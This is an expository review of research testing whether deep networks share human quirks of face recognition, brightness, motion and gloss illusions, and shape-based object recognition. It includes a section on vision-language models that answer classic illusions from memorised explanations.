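Faces allow a sharper test than general object recognition because people process them in peculiar ways that a trained network may or may not reproduce. One is the inversion effect, the unusually large loss of accuracy when a face is upside down. People are also worse at recognising faces from ethnic groups they seldom meet (the other-race effect). Some parts of the ventral stream, the best known being the fusiform face area (FFA), respond mainly to faces.

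Psychologists have argued for decades about whether these peculiarities come from partly inborn mechanisms that deal only with faces, or from expertise that people could equally develop for birds or cars by learning to tell many of them apart.

Practice clearly affects how well people recognise faces. *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization* (Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel, 2026) reviews studies in which people of Asian descent, adopted by European families as young children, recognised White faces as well as Asian ones, or better. But these studies can't isolate the effect of practice, because people, unlike networks, also bring inborn tendencies and social motives to every face they meet.

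### Networks that tell people apart

Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, trained convolutional networks on different tasks and looked for the peculiarities of human face recognition:

| Training task | Result |
|---|---|
| Identifying people by their faces | Worse with inverted faces and with faces of less familiar races; human-like pattern of which faces seem similar |
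| Naming objects | None of these effects |
| Naming objects and detecting faces, with as much exposure to faces as the first network | None of these effects |
| Identifying people from inverted faces | Better with inverted faces than upright ones |
| Identifying types of car | Worse with inverted cars |

The network that detected faces is the most informative control. It was trained on as many faces as the network that identified people, so exposure to faces is not enough to produce the effects. A network can detect faces using only the features they all share, but to identify people it must use the small differences between them. People also seem to need practice at identifying individuals. Guy and colleagues cite evidence that adults get better at recognising faces of another age group if they have to tell the individuals apart, but not if they merely see many of them.

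The last two rows of the table show that the inversion effect appears for whatever the network learned to tell apart, in whichever orientation it learned it, so the effect requires neither faces nor the upright position. This supports the expertise side of the dispute, but it does not prove that people also acquire the effect through practice.

*Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024) seems to contradict the second row, since it reports inversion effects for faces in networks trained on objects. The effects were slightly smaller than in people, and only one network showed an inversion effect for objects. But these networks had to tell faces from objects, not one person from another. An upside-down face can be harder to recognise as a face, and general training on photographs may be enough to produce that difficulty. The result does not show that such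 training also produces the difficulty people have in identifying upside-down faces.

### More practice, larger effects

If practice causes these effects, they should grow with it. Guy and colleagues trained 1,224 networks of the same design on photographs of White adults, using between 2 and 1,000 people and between 1 and 300 photographs of each. The networks then compared pairs of new photographs. The score was the probability that two photographs of one person are closer together in the network's representation than two photographs of different people, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows how much lower the score was for unfamiliar kinds of face:

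| Training photographs | Loss for inverted faces | Loss for Asian faces | Loss for infants' faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The losses grew mainly because the networks improved so much with upright White adults, while their scores for inverted faces stayed low. Children also become much better with upright faces as they grow but hardly improve with inverted ones. It made no clear difference whether 10,000 photographs showed a few people many times or many people a few times.

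Networks trained on Asian faces do better with Asian faces than with White ones, so the effect in general can't be due to harder Asian test pairs, although the loss for Asian faces in this test might be. Akbari and Dobs also found in 2025 that training on both groups greatly reduces the difference. Guy and colleagues trained no networks on babies' faces, so the result for infants may only mean that babies look more alike.

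The nearest human equivalent of a network trained on inverted faces is a man born with his head upside down, who lacks the usual advantage for upright faces. Brad Duchaine and colleagues, who described his case in 2023, still attributed upright face perception to evolved mechanisms as well as experience. Guy and colleagues are similarly careful, concluding that practice is enough to produce the effects in an artificial system but leaving open what else contributes in people. Their networks received a name with every photograph, while a baby sees a few people repeatedly, mostly without labels.

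### Why faces might get an area of their own

A network could show an inversion effect without having any units reserved for faces. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network trained to recognize both faces and objects would develop separate units for each. According to The Transmitter, their network had more than 100 million adjustable parameters and learned to name 450 types of object and 1,700 celebrities. Its design did not set units aside for either task.

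The researchers then tested the network with different groups of units disabled. Removing some units damaged face recognition, and removing others damaged object recognition. Removing units from an early layer, where they respond to simple shapes, harmed both abilities equally. So the network used the same early processing for both tasks but separate later stages, probably because edges and curves help with both, while the details that distinguish two celebrities are of little use for telling a chair from a table. In MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, Kanwisher says the brain has a separate face system because "that is what an optimized solution looks like".

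The account made at least one surprising prediction. Dobs and her colleagues trained a network to categorise food as well. They expected no division because nobody had found a food area in the visual cortex, but the network separated food. Other groups have since found areas in the human brain that specialise in food.

But the networks' tendency to divide may be too widespread to explain the brain's specialisation. They separated other categories too, to varying degrees, whereas the human visual cortex has distinct areas for only a few. Dobs expects people with a lot of experience of cars to have some neurons that specialise in them, so the amount of practice may determine which categories get an area. The networks also don't explain why the FFA is in roughly the same place in everyone, because their face units need not lie next to one another.

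### Face units without a face task

The joint-training account assumes that identifying people is one of the tasks. Jacob Prince, George Alvarez and Talia Konkle argue in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* that no face task is needed. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet photographs, without labels, using an objective called Barlow Twins after Horace Barlow. The network receives two altered copies of each photograph, and *C*ᵢⱼ is the correlation, over many photographs, between output *i* for one copy and output *j* for the other. Training minimises

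*L* = Σᵢ (1 − *C*ᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ *C*ᵢⱼ².

The first term requires each output to stay the same when the photograph is cropped or recoloured. The second penalises different outputs for carrying the same information, which is Barlow's redundancy reduction. The formula does not refer to faces or any other category.

Prince and colleagues searched the trained network for face units the way researchers locate the FFA, by comparing responses to faces with responses to bodies, scenes, words and objects. They found units selective for faces, and others selective for bodies, scenes or words. An untrained network had fewer selective units, and those units' preferences did not hold for a new set of pictures.

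These units also mattered for recognition. The researchers trained a simple classifier to name ImageNet's categories from the network's output, then switched off all the face units. Accuracy on the ten worst-affected categories fell by 53 percentage points. These categories included several breeds of dog, as well as seat belts and cradles, whose images often include people. Switching off the scene units barely reduced accuracy on the same ten categories. Dobs and colleagues had found that separate abilities could be damaged after joint training, and this result shows that the same can happen without joint training.

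The face units predicted the FFA's responses to everyday photographs with a correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.32 for a network of the same design trained only to identify people. This gap is weaker evidence against an explanation based on face recognition than it looks, because the test used all kinds of scenes, and training only on faces does not reward a network for distinguishing a kitchen from a beach. Joint training would, but Prince and colleagues did not test a jointly trained network. They also acknowledge that they did not check how well the two networks predict the FFA's responses to different faces.

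Other researchers have made that comparison, and the results mostly favour the general networks. For example, Grossman and colleagues recorded from face-selective neurons in 33 patients. Networks trained on ImageNet matched the recordings better than face-trained networks did, even when every picture was a face. But networks trained only on objects are poor at identifying people, which the FFA presumably helps to do. Prince and colleagues predict that contrastive learning would overcome this too if the photographs included enough different faces, but this hasn't been settled.

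Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, examined more closely what such face units respond to. They showed 40 types of image to 32 people in a scanner and to eight self-supervised networks. The correlation between the responses of the networks' face units and those of the FFA averaged 0.73, and was still 0.59 without the pictures of faces. Both responded more strongly to round objects than to angular ones, and to animals than to objects. Both also responded to things that look like faces (pareidolia), such as some handbags and electrical sockets.

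Two of the FFA's preferences were missing from many of the networks. The FFA responds more to cartoon faces than to objects, but only one network did, and four responded more to objects. The FFA also responds more to a pair of eyes than to objects, but only four networks did. Janini and Cichy suggest that the best model would learn to distinguish individual faces while also learning from a wide range of other images.

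Work on pareidolia suggests a similar combination. In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) trained networks on different mixtures of face identification, face detection and object categorisation, then compared them with human behaviour and brain activity. They attribute human-like pareidolia to training networks to recognise both faces and objects. General learning therefore explains fairly well why some units prefer faces, but reproducing human difficulties with identity still seems to require training networks to tell individuals apart.

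### Growing up without faces

Researchers can remove faces from an animal's experience as well as from a network's. For *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (2017), Arcaro, Schade and colleagues raised three macaques by hand, wearing welders' masks to hide their own faces. The animals had toys, company and plenty to look at, and could hear and smell other monkeys but not see them. Normally raised macaques have clear face patches, the monkey equivalent of the FFA and its neighbours, by about 200 days of age. The three deprived animals had weak, inconsistent or absent responses to faces, but their patches for hands, bodies and scenes developed in the usual places.

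This is difficult to reconcile with a face area that develops regardless of experience. Arcaro and colleagues propose that, at birth, a map of the visual field already extends through the whole visual system. Infant monkeys look directly at faces, so faces repeatedly stimulate the parts of the map for central vision, and face patches form there. This would explain why face patches appear in consistent locations, which the networks do not explain. The deprived monkeys did not look at faces more than at other things. Arcaro and colleagues take this as evidence that looking at faces is not an inborn habit, but an inborn preference that fades without use would give the same result.

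A network trained without faces did better than the face-deprived monkeys. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed every ImageNet photograph in which they found a human or other primate face, including cartoons, and trained AlexNet on the remaining 662,619. Some of its feature maps still responded most to faces, though less selectively than in the ordinary network. With a newly trained classifier on top, it distinguished 133 people slightly better than the ordinary network did. Features learned from other things can evidently be used for faces. However, the screening covered only primate and human-like faces, so the network may have learned from many dog faces, a substitute the monkeys didn't have.

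The timing of experience with faces also matters in primates. Sharma and Livingstone (2025) report in *The role of early visual experience on facial expression and identity tuning* that monkeys raised without faces prefer looking at hands and have neurons selective for them. In further work, Sharma and colleagues followed deprived monkeys through years of normal contact with faces. The monkeys began to look at faces and developed face-selective neurons, but many of these neurons also responded to hands, and their tuning for identity, expression and viewpoint remained poor. Similarly, when people meet faces of another race after about age 12, this does not remove the other-race effect. The networks in the face studies learned from a fixed collection of photographs throughout training, so they cannot show why early experience should count for more.

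### What infants have before much practice

Human infants have face-selective responses early, although studies disagree about how early. Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues found them in brain scans of 65 infants aged 2.6 to 9.6 months (*Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*, 2024). *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* (2024), which used scalp electrodes, reported them only after four months. But *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old* (2026) reported stronger responses to pictures that young infants can see more easily, so some of the apparent delay may come from blurry eyesight. The review *Face detection mechanisms* (2024) describes a response to face-like patterns in babies one to four days old, which is too soon for much learning.

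Even an early response to faces may not come from machinery built for them. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, scanned 101 two-month-olds looking at 12 categories of animals and objects, deliberately leaving out faces. The ventral visual cortex already distinguished the categories, and the similarities between its responses resembled those in a trained network. If two-month-olds can distinguish categories not thought to have their own inborn machinery, an early response to faces might come from the same general process. The response in newborns is harder to explain this way. It could reflect a simple inborn preference that leads infants to see more faces, which they can then learn from.

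### Neurons that change what they respond to

A network may produce the right behaviour by a different process from the brain's. In one theory of specialised face processing, the brain first detects a face and only then analyses its features. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026), Shi and colleagues tested this idea in the face patches of macaques. According to The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate*, the neurons at first respond to images of any object, then rapidly switch to responding only to faces. The switch probably marks when the brain has detected a face and starts to work out what it looks like.

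On this evidence, the same neurons switch from general to specialised processing from one moment to the next. A unit in an ordinary convolutional network cannot do this, because training fixes its tuning and it gives only one response to each picture. Such a network can still show why identifying people leads to an inversion effect, but its separate groups of face and object units are at best a rough guide to how the face patches work.

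## Illusions and surface appearance: do networks make our mistakes?

The face networks' trouble with inverted faces was more informative than their success with upright ones, and errors are more informative than successes in perception generally. A person and a network that both judge a pale surface to be pale may agree simply because it is pale, even if they reached the answer in completely different ways. But if both judge a dark surface to be pale, its actual shade can't explain the agreement, so they probably judge surfaces in a similar way.

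A mistake shared by a network and people is stronger evidence of similarity when many other mistakes were possible. An illusion of brightness can only make something look too light or too dark, so a network that makes some error will match people half the time by chance. It would match them on ten unrelated illusions by chance about once in a thousand tries. But illusions are often related. Take a filter with a centre-surround receptive field, whose output is 1.5 times the brightness of a patch minus 0.5 times the brightness around it. A patch of brightness 0.5 gives 0.65 on a dark background of 0.2 and 0.35 on a light background of 0.8. People also see the patch as lighter on the dark background. The same filter produces several other well-known illusions, so ten matches may be no stronger as evidence than one or two independent ones. Better evidence comes from illusions that shift perception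 in opposite directions, or from errors that vary from image to image.

### Judging a surface in unknown light

The light that reaches the eye from a matte surface depends on both the surface and the lighting. If *R* is the surface's reflectance (the fraction of light it reflects) and *I* is the strength of the illumination, the eye receives

*S* = *R* × *I*.

A pixel value of 0.3 could come from a dark surface (reflectance 0.3) in full light or a paler one (0.6) in half light. Corney and Lotto (2007), in *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?*, trained 50 networks to resolve this ambiguity. Each had 400 inputs, one for each pixel of a 20-by-20 image, and only four units between the inputs and the output. The images showed overlapping discs of random greys under uneven light and had some of the statistics of natural scenes. Each network learned to estimate the reflectance at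 the centre of the image from examples labelled with the true value.

On new images, 79 per cent of the networks' answers were within 0.2 of the true reflectance. Corney and Lotto then tested them on illusions. They counted a network as reproducing an illusion if it gave different reflectances for identical patches and the difference went the same way as in people. The answer for a patch of 0.5 was 0.36 too high on the darkest background and 0.17 too low on the lightest. Dark backgrounds also have the larger effect in people. Corney and Lotto's explanation is that neither *R* nor *I* can exceed 1, which leaves more room for error in dark regions. If *S* is 0.7, the reflectance must lie between 0.7 and 1, but if *S* is 0.1, it can be anything from 0.1 to 1.

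White's illusion is a harder test because it goes against ordinary contrast. In a pattern of black and white stripes, a grey patch on a white stripe looks darker than the same grey on a black stripe, even when most of the first patch's border touches black. The centre-surround filter above would make that patch look lighter. The trained networks showed both White's illusion and ordinary contrast.

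The networks had learned White's illusion from the fifth of their training scenes in which strips of a second surface stood in front of the first, under separate lighting, like branches in front of a wall. When Corney and Lotto trained other networks without these strips, White's illusion disappeared and the contrast illusions remained. This is the most informative result in the study, although they mention it only as unpublished data. A surface at another depth may be in different light, so it is weak evidence about the light on the target, and the networks had apparently learned to discount it. Corney and Lotto also found that the illusions grew stronger during training as the networks' errors shrank, which makes sense if the illusions are a by-product of judging reflectance well.

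Corney and Lotto conclude that all animals with vision must experience such illusions. This goes well beyond their evidence, which comes from networks with four hidden units in a world of grey discs. For most effects, they compared only the direction with published human results, and they did not test people on their images. Modern networks can estimate reflectance in far more realistic scenes, but *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy* (Flachot, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that these networks handle changes in lighting differently from human observers. Learning to estimate reflectance may make some illusions likely, but it does not guarantee that a network will estimate reflectance the way people do.

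### Illusions in networks that restore images

A network can also show brightness illusions without learning anything about surfaces. In 2019, Alexander Gomez-Villa and colleagues trained convolutional networks to remove noise or blur from photographs, then gave them pictures of illusions. In the restored images, patches that had been identical differed in brightness and colour, in the directions people report. These networks belong to the same family as the autoencoders with human-like contrast sensitivity. The two results are probably connected, because a filter that weakens very broad patterns makes a patch's output depend on its background.

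The group was more cautious in its 2020 follow-up. Some of the networks' illusions differed from human ones, and deeper, more flexible networks could be worse at reproducing human illusions. As with contrast sensitivity, matching human perception seems to require a simple network as well as the right task.

Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, examined the internal activity of nine much larger networks. Six had learned to remove noise, mostly as part of generating images, and three had learned to classify objects. The networks were shown 35 colour illusions, each containing two physically identical regions that look different to people. For every layer, Ranka and Chopra measured how much the activity differed between the two regions and divided the average difference by its standard deviation across images.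 This ratio reached at least 0.5 in some layer of every denoising network, while in the classifiers it stayed at about 0.5 or below.

The clearest comparison is between two transformers that process images in similar ways. The one trained to remove noise reached 0.71, and the one trained to classify reached 0.29. Ranka and Chopra conclude that the task matters more than the architecture. However, one untrained copy of the denoising transformer reached 0.74, so its architecture can produce the effect without training.

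Their measure is also easier to satisfy than Corney and Lotto's, because it ignores the direction of the difference. A network could pass even if it treated the patch that people see as lighter as the darker one. They had a better test for simple greyscale illusions, where activity in one layer of a denoising network correlated at 0.78 with the predictions of an established model of human brightness perception. The correlation was near zero across the 35 colour images, but that model was not designed for colour.

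When Ranka and Chopra copied a network's internal activity for an illusion into its processing of a plain version of the picture, the output image did not measurably change. Gomez-Villa and colleagues, however, reported in 2025 that image generators shift colours in a human-like direction at intermediate steps. The two groups measured different things, and without agreement on what to measure, it is hard to say whether such a network has the illusion.

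### Motion in a still picture

In Akiyoshi Kitaoka's *Rotating Snakes*, rings of coloured segments seem to turn although nothing moves. The effect depends on the order of light and dark within each repeating group of segments, and small eye movements and blinks help trigger it.

Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018), in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, asked whether a brain that constantly predicts its next input would make this mistake. They used PredNet, a network based on the theory of predictive coding, in which each layer predicts its input and passes on only the error. They trained it to predict the next frame of videos from cameras on the caps of visitors to Disney World. The test had three steps:

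1. They gave the trained network 20 identical copies of a still picture.
2. The network predicted the next frame, and then the one after that.
3. A standard program tracked points from one predicted frame to the next and calculated how they moved.

After about 400,000 training frames, the predicted rings rotated in the direction people see. Control pictures had the same shapes and colours, arranged in an order that looks still to people. They produced almost no movement and no rotation, which rules out the possibility that PredNet adds rotation to anything round. However, the predicted motion was tiny. Points in a picture of four rings moved 0.08 pixels per frame on average, compared with 0.01 in the control. All four rings also turned at once, which people are unlikely to see because a ring tends to seem to stop when they attend to it.

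The result has proved fragile. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, reproduced it but found that it varied between networks with the same design and did not consistently agree with measurements from people and neurons. The original researchers also disclosed, in *Sample Weight Models for Predictive Coding Deep Neural Network*, that a bug had made their training video repeat frames, and released a network trained on a corrected version. In support of the result, Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues (2022), in *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images*, ran the predictive networks on 1,500 pictures and found that the networks clearly separated a group of motion illusions from the rest.

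Even a robust match would not show that prediction causes the illusion. Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020), in *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity*, reproduced the illusion with an array of standard motion detectors whose responses level off for strong signals. Their model is untrained and has no adjustable parameters. It also predicts that certain shades of grey make the rings appear to turn the other way, which people do see. When a network makes the same mistake as people, that is evidence that they share a computation, but that computation could have come from training on any of several tasks, or from no training at all.

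Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, tested ten other models, most of them built to report how each point moves between frames. The models saw *Rotating Snakes* held still, appearing suddenly, or jumping slightly as it would on the retina when the eyes move. The researchers compared each model's predicted motion *P* with an ideal rotation *R*:

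ρ = Σ *P*ᵢ · *R*ᵢ / (|*P*| |*R*|),

where the sum covers all the points in the picture. The score is 1 for rotation in the direction people see, −1 for rotation the other way, and 0 for unrelated motion.

Nine of the ten models correctly predicted real rotation, but most scored near zero on the illusion. Only one, Dual, partly succeeded, mainly when the picture made small jumps. Its predicted rotation was patchy, and was in the wrong direction for red-green versions, which people see turning the same way as the others. The models mostly failed on related illusions too, but Dual and a similar model predicted different motions for the centre and surround of the Ouchi pattern, whose centre seems to slide against its surround.

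The score is somewhat unfair in the jumping condition because it penalises models for correctly detecting the jump. A model that predicted perfect illusory rotation plus a uniform shift ten times as strong would score only 0.10. This penalty can't explain the failures with still pictures, though, and the maps of predicted motion also looked unlike what people perceive.

Dual has one pathway for moving patterns of brightness and another for more complex moving features. When Rosario and colleagues retrained it without one pathway or the other, its match with people fell substantially each time, although it still estimated real rotation accurately. Two other models trained on Dual's data also matched people much less well. Removing two types of moving object from Dual's training data largely eliminated the match. A model can therefore estimate real motion well without producing the illusion,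 which seems to require both a particular architecture and particular training. PredNet was not among the ten models, so these results do not directly contradict the 2018 study.

### Why bumpy surfaces look glossier

Gloss offers a more precise test than these illusions because people's errors vary from image to image. A glossy surface reflects its surroundings like a weak mirror, but the pattern of highlights also depends on the surface's shape and the lighting. People confuse these causes, so if two surfaces have the same finish, the bumpier one usually looks glossier.

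Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021), in *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, compared two ways of learning about gloss. They rendered 10,000 images of bumpy surfaces, some glossy and some matte, in six natural lighting environments. Ten supervised networks learned to classify each surface as glossy or matte. Ten unsupervised networks, given no labels, learned to summarise each image in ten numbers and to predict each pixel from this summary and the pixels before it.

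To get gloss judgements from the unsupervised networks, the researchers needed a read-out. They used labels to find the flat boundary that best separated glossy from matte images in the space of the ten numbers, and took an image's distance from this boundary as its predicted gloss. They applied the same read-out to the supervised networks. Both types were almost perfect at telling glossy from matte, with 99.3 per cent correct for the unsupervised networks and 99.4 per cent for the supervised ones. Accuracy therefore could not show which was more like a person, but their errors could:

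| Test | Unsupervised | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Gloss ratings of 50 new surfaces (*R*²) | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Changes in apparent gloss as bumps deepen (*R*²) | 0.71 | −1.45 |

*R*² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average human judgement, and negative for predictions worse than that. The supervised networks mostly predicted the opposite of what people saw. For the second test, Storrs and colleagues chose 20 image sequences because the two types of network disagreed on them. This makes the gap larger than it would be for typical images, but it also makes the test decisive. For 18 of the 20 sequences, the unsupervised networks correctly predicted whether apparent gloss would keep rising or peak at a middle depth.

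In the first test, the unsupervised networks predicted people's ratings better than the true reflectance did (0.84 against 0.73), so a network that judged gloss perfectly would have done worse. The unsupervised networks probably did better because they had to summarise the whole image, whereas training with labels rewards a network for ignoring everything except gloss. Summarising the whole image separates gloss from shape and lighting only partly, and the confusions that remain resemble ours.

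Learning without labels isn't enough, because a simpler autoencoder predicted the ratings less well than the true reflectance did. But the match held when the training scenes changed. A network trained on ten new shapes under 50 new lighting environments made similar predictions and still did better than the supervised networks.

Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues (2026), in *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks*, confirmed with a wider range of objects that supervised training on true reflectance fails to reproduce human gloss judgements. They asked 295 people to judge the gloss of 3,888 rendered objects. The average judgements correlated only 0.52 with the true reflectance, but one person's judgements typically correlated 0.86 with those of the others, so people made similar errors. A deep network trained on the true values, with several hundred thousand extra images,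 reached a correlation of about 0.9 with the truth but stayed below 0.5 with people's judgements.

The researchers then trained networks on the human judgements instead. One with a single 15-by-15-pixel filter reached 0.65, better than any network trained on true reflectance. The filter responds to bright spots and diagonal streaks, which are typical shapes of highlights. Because these networks were fitted to human judgements rather than optimised for a task, they can show what people may be computing but not why. Morimoto and colleagues suggest that people judge gloss with simple filters that also serve other visual tasks. This fits the unsupervised account fairly well, but they did not include unsupervised networks in their comparison, so the advantage that Storrs and colleagues found still needs testing on these more varied objects.

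### Models that know the textbook answer

Multimodal language models, also called vision-language models, can answer questions about both illusions and faint patterns. But the famous illusions are all over the internet, usually with an explanation of what people see and what is really there. A model trained on these explanations can give either answer from memory, so giving the human answer is weak evidence that it sees the illusion as people do.

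*Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two arcs of different lengths. GPT-4o and Qwen mistook the picture for the well-known illusion in which the arcs are equal.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, a study from January, tested for this systematically. They took 27 classic illusions, such as two equal circles that look unequal because one has large neighbours and the other small ones. They then altered the figures so that the circles really did differ, by amounts that ranged from subtle to obvious. As a control, they made the same change in pictures without the neighbouring circles. A model had to answer both "are they the same?" and "are they different?" correctly to score. The table gives the percentage correct for four of the 15 models, all released in 2025:

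| Model | Illusion, original | Illusion, altered | Control, original | Control, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92 | 4 | 97 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68 | 28 | 89 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 | 51 | 84 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22 | 14 | 74 | 11 |

GPT-5 looked immune to illusions until the figures changed, when its accuracy fell by 87 points on the illusions and 44 on the controls. The drop on the controls shows that part of the failure was ordinary difficulty in seeing small differences. The rest appeared only when the picture resembled a famous illusion, which suggests that the model was relying on memory. Claude Opus 4.1 lost about 40 points on both, and the small Qwen model lost far more on the controls, so these two may mainly have had trouble seeing the difference at all.

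Telling GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised its score on altered size illusions by 64 points but lowered its score on the originals by 84. It could evidently detect many of the differences in the altered versions, but the instruction also made it report differences that were not there.

Eiji Watanabe, who led the *Rotating Snakes* study, tried to keep models from relying on recall by using new drawings. For *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026), he drew 25 illusions in varied colours and layouts, along with versions that reversed the misleading elements and controls that removed them. He showed them to two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. The models rarely gave the illusory answer when asked which line was actually longer, but they usually did when asked which *looked* longer, even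 after he had told them the truth. People similarly keep seeing an illusion after they understand it.

Many answers changed with the drawing. After learning the truth, and when it could reason before replying, Sonnet picked the illusory side in 85 per cent of the cases where it chose a side, across the normal and reversed versions. But for five figures, at least one of the models also gave the illusory answer to the controls. Both models reported a triangle in a version of the Kanizsa figure whose corner shapes faced outwards, although people see no triangle there.

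Reversing a figure guards against a memorised answer such as "the top line", but not against a memorised rule. A model can learn that a line with outward-pointing fins looks longer and apply that rule to any new drawing. Watanabe acknowledges that his data can't distinguish knowledge of such a rule from a human-like way of seeing.

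## Recognising objects by shape: which training brings networks closer to people?

Ordinary photographs rarely show whether a person or network recognises objects by shape or by texture, because a cat has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur. Images in which shape and texture conflict can, like illusions, separate observers who would otherwise give the same answers. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made such images with a program that repaints one picture in the texture of another, producing, for example, an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. People mostly identified the objects by shape, whereas networks trained on ImageNet mostly identified them by texture.

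The networks had learned to recognise objects differently from people, using a clue that really was in the image, the elephant skin. Training to name photographs rewards any clue that predicts the label, and a patch of skin or fur is often enough. This is a problem for the idea that people see as they do because they need to recognise objects, since the networks learned to do the same thing in a different way. Researchers have since tried many changes to the training to find which one brings networks closer to people.

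### Two ways to measure the difference

Shape bias is the share of shape choices among the answers that name either the shape or the texture. Here is an invented example with 100 images:

| | Names the shape | Names the texture | Names something else | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 86 | 4 | 10 | 0.96 |
| Network A | 30 | 60 | 10 | 0.33 |
| Network B | 9 | 1 | 90 | 0.90 |

Network B's shape bias makes it look almost human, although its answers to 90 of the 100 images are wrong by either standard. Shape bias ignores overall accuracy, so a network can score highly while recognising very little. The first two rows are close to real values. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) reports a shape bias of about 0.96 for adults and between 0.2 and 0.4 for most networks.

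Error consistency measures whether two observers get the same images wrong. If *p*ₒ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, error consistency is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

The chance level depends on the two observers' accuracies, *a*₁ and *a*₂:

*p*ₑ = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂).

Suppose a person names ten pictures and gets numbers 9 and 10 wrong. Three networks name the same pictures:

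| | Pictures wrong | *p*ₒ | *p*ₑ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 8 and 9 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Network B | 1 and 2 | 0.60 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| Network C | none | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Networks A and C agree with the person equally often, but C's agreement comes entirely from its perfect accuracy. Network B is as accurate as the person but makes quite different mistakes.

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues combined these measures in a benchmark of 17 sets of altered images, such as silhouettes, sketches and photographs with added noise. The benchmark includes 85,120 answers from 90 people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second before a noise pattern replaced it. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) report in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that error consistency between two people averages 0.43 on this benchmark.

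### Much more data

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2021) included networks trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. Later networks have also closed only part of the gap. ViT-22B, a transformer with 22 billion parameters, has a shape bias of 0.87, but one of the largest OpenCLIP networks, trained on about two billion captioned images, reaches only 0.60. ViT-22B names 80 per cent of the altered images correctly and the OpenCLIP network 78 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for people. But the two networks' error consistency with people is only 0.26 and 0.28 respectively.

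These networks therefore recognise distorted images at least as well as people do, but they tend to get different images wrong. The network with the higher shape bias has slightly lower error consistency, so the two measures do not always improve together. The networks differ from earlier ones in size, architecture and training task as well as data, so their scores cannot show how much the data alone contributed.

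### Learning to generate images, or receiving less detail

Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Robert Geirhos (2024) used networks trained to generate images as classifiers. An ordinary, "discriminative" classifier estimates how probable each label is given the image, whereas a generative one estimates how probable the image is given each label. The researcher then picks the label that makes the image most probable. According to Wolff and colleagues, Google's image generator Imagen, used this way, reached a shape bias of 0.99 and an error consistency of 0.31, the most human-like behaviour of any network until then.

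Theories of human vision differ in the same way. One holds that the brain works from the image to a label, while the other holds that it has a model of how the world produces images and looks for the causes that best explain the current one. If learning to generate images had made Imagen human-like, that would support the second theory.

But Imagen also differed from its competitors in a more mundane way. It received every picture shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, about a twelfth of the pixels in the usual 224 by 224. Shrinking a picture removes its finest detail, which carries much of the texture. Wolff and colleagues therefore took the OpenCLIP network, which is not generative, left its weights alone and reduced the detail in the test images. They either shrank each picture to Imagen's size and enlarged it again, or blurred it:

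| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP, ordinary images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, shrunken images | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Shrinking the images more than closed the gap with Imagen in error consistency and closed about four-fifths of the gap in shape bias. Blurring them did better on both. Jaini and colleagues had suspected that the noise in Imagen's training might matter, and raised an ordinary network's shape bias to 0.78 by retraining it with such noise. Wolff and colleagues got 0.80 from a similar network by blurring the test images, without retraining. Nearly every network they tried became more human-like when they removed fine detail, although error consistency fell again if they removed too much.

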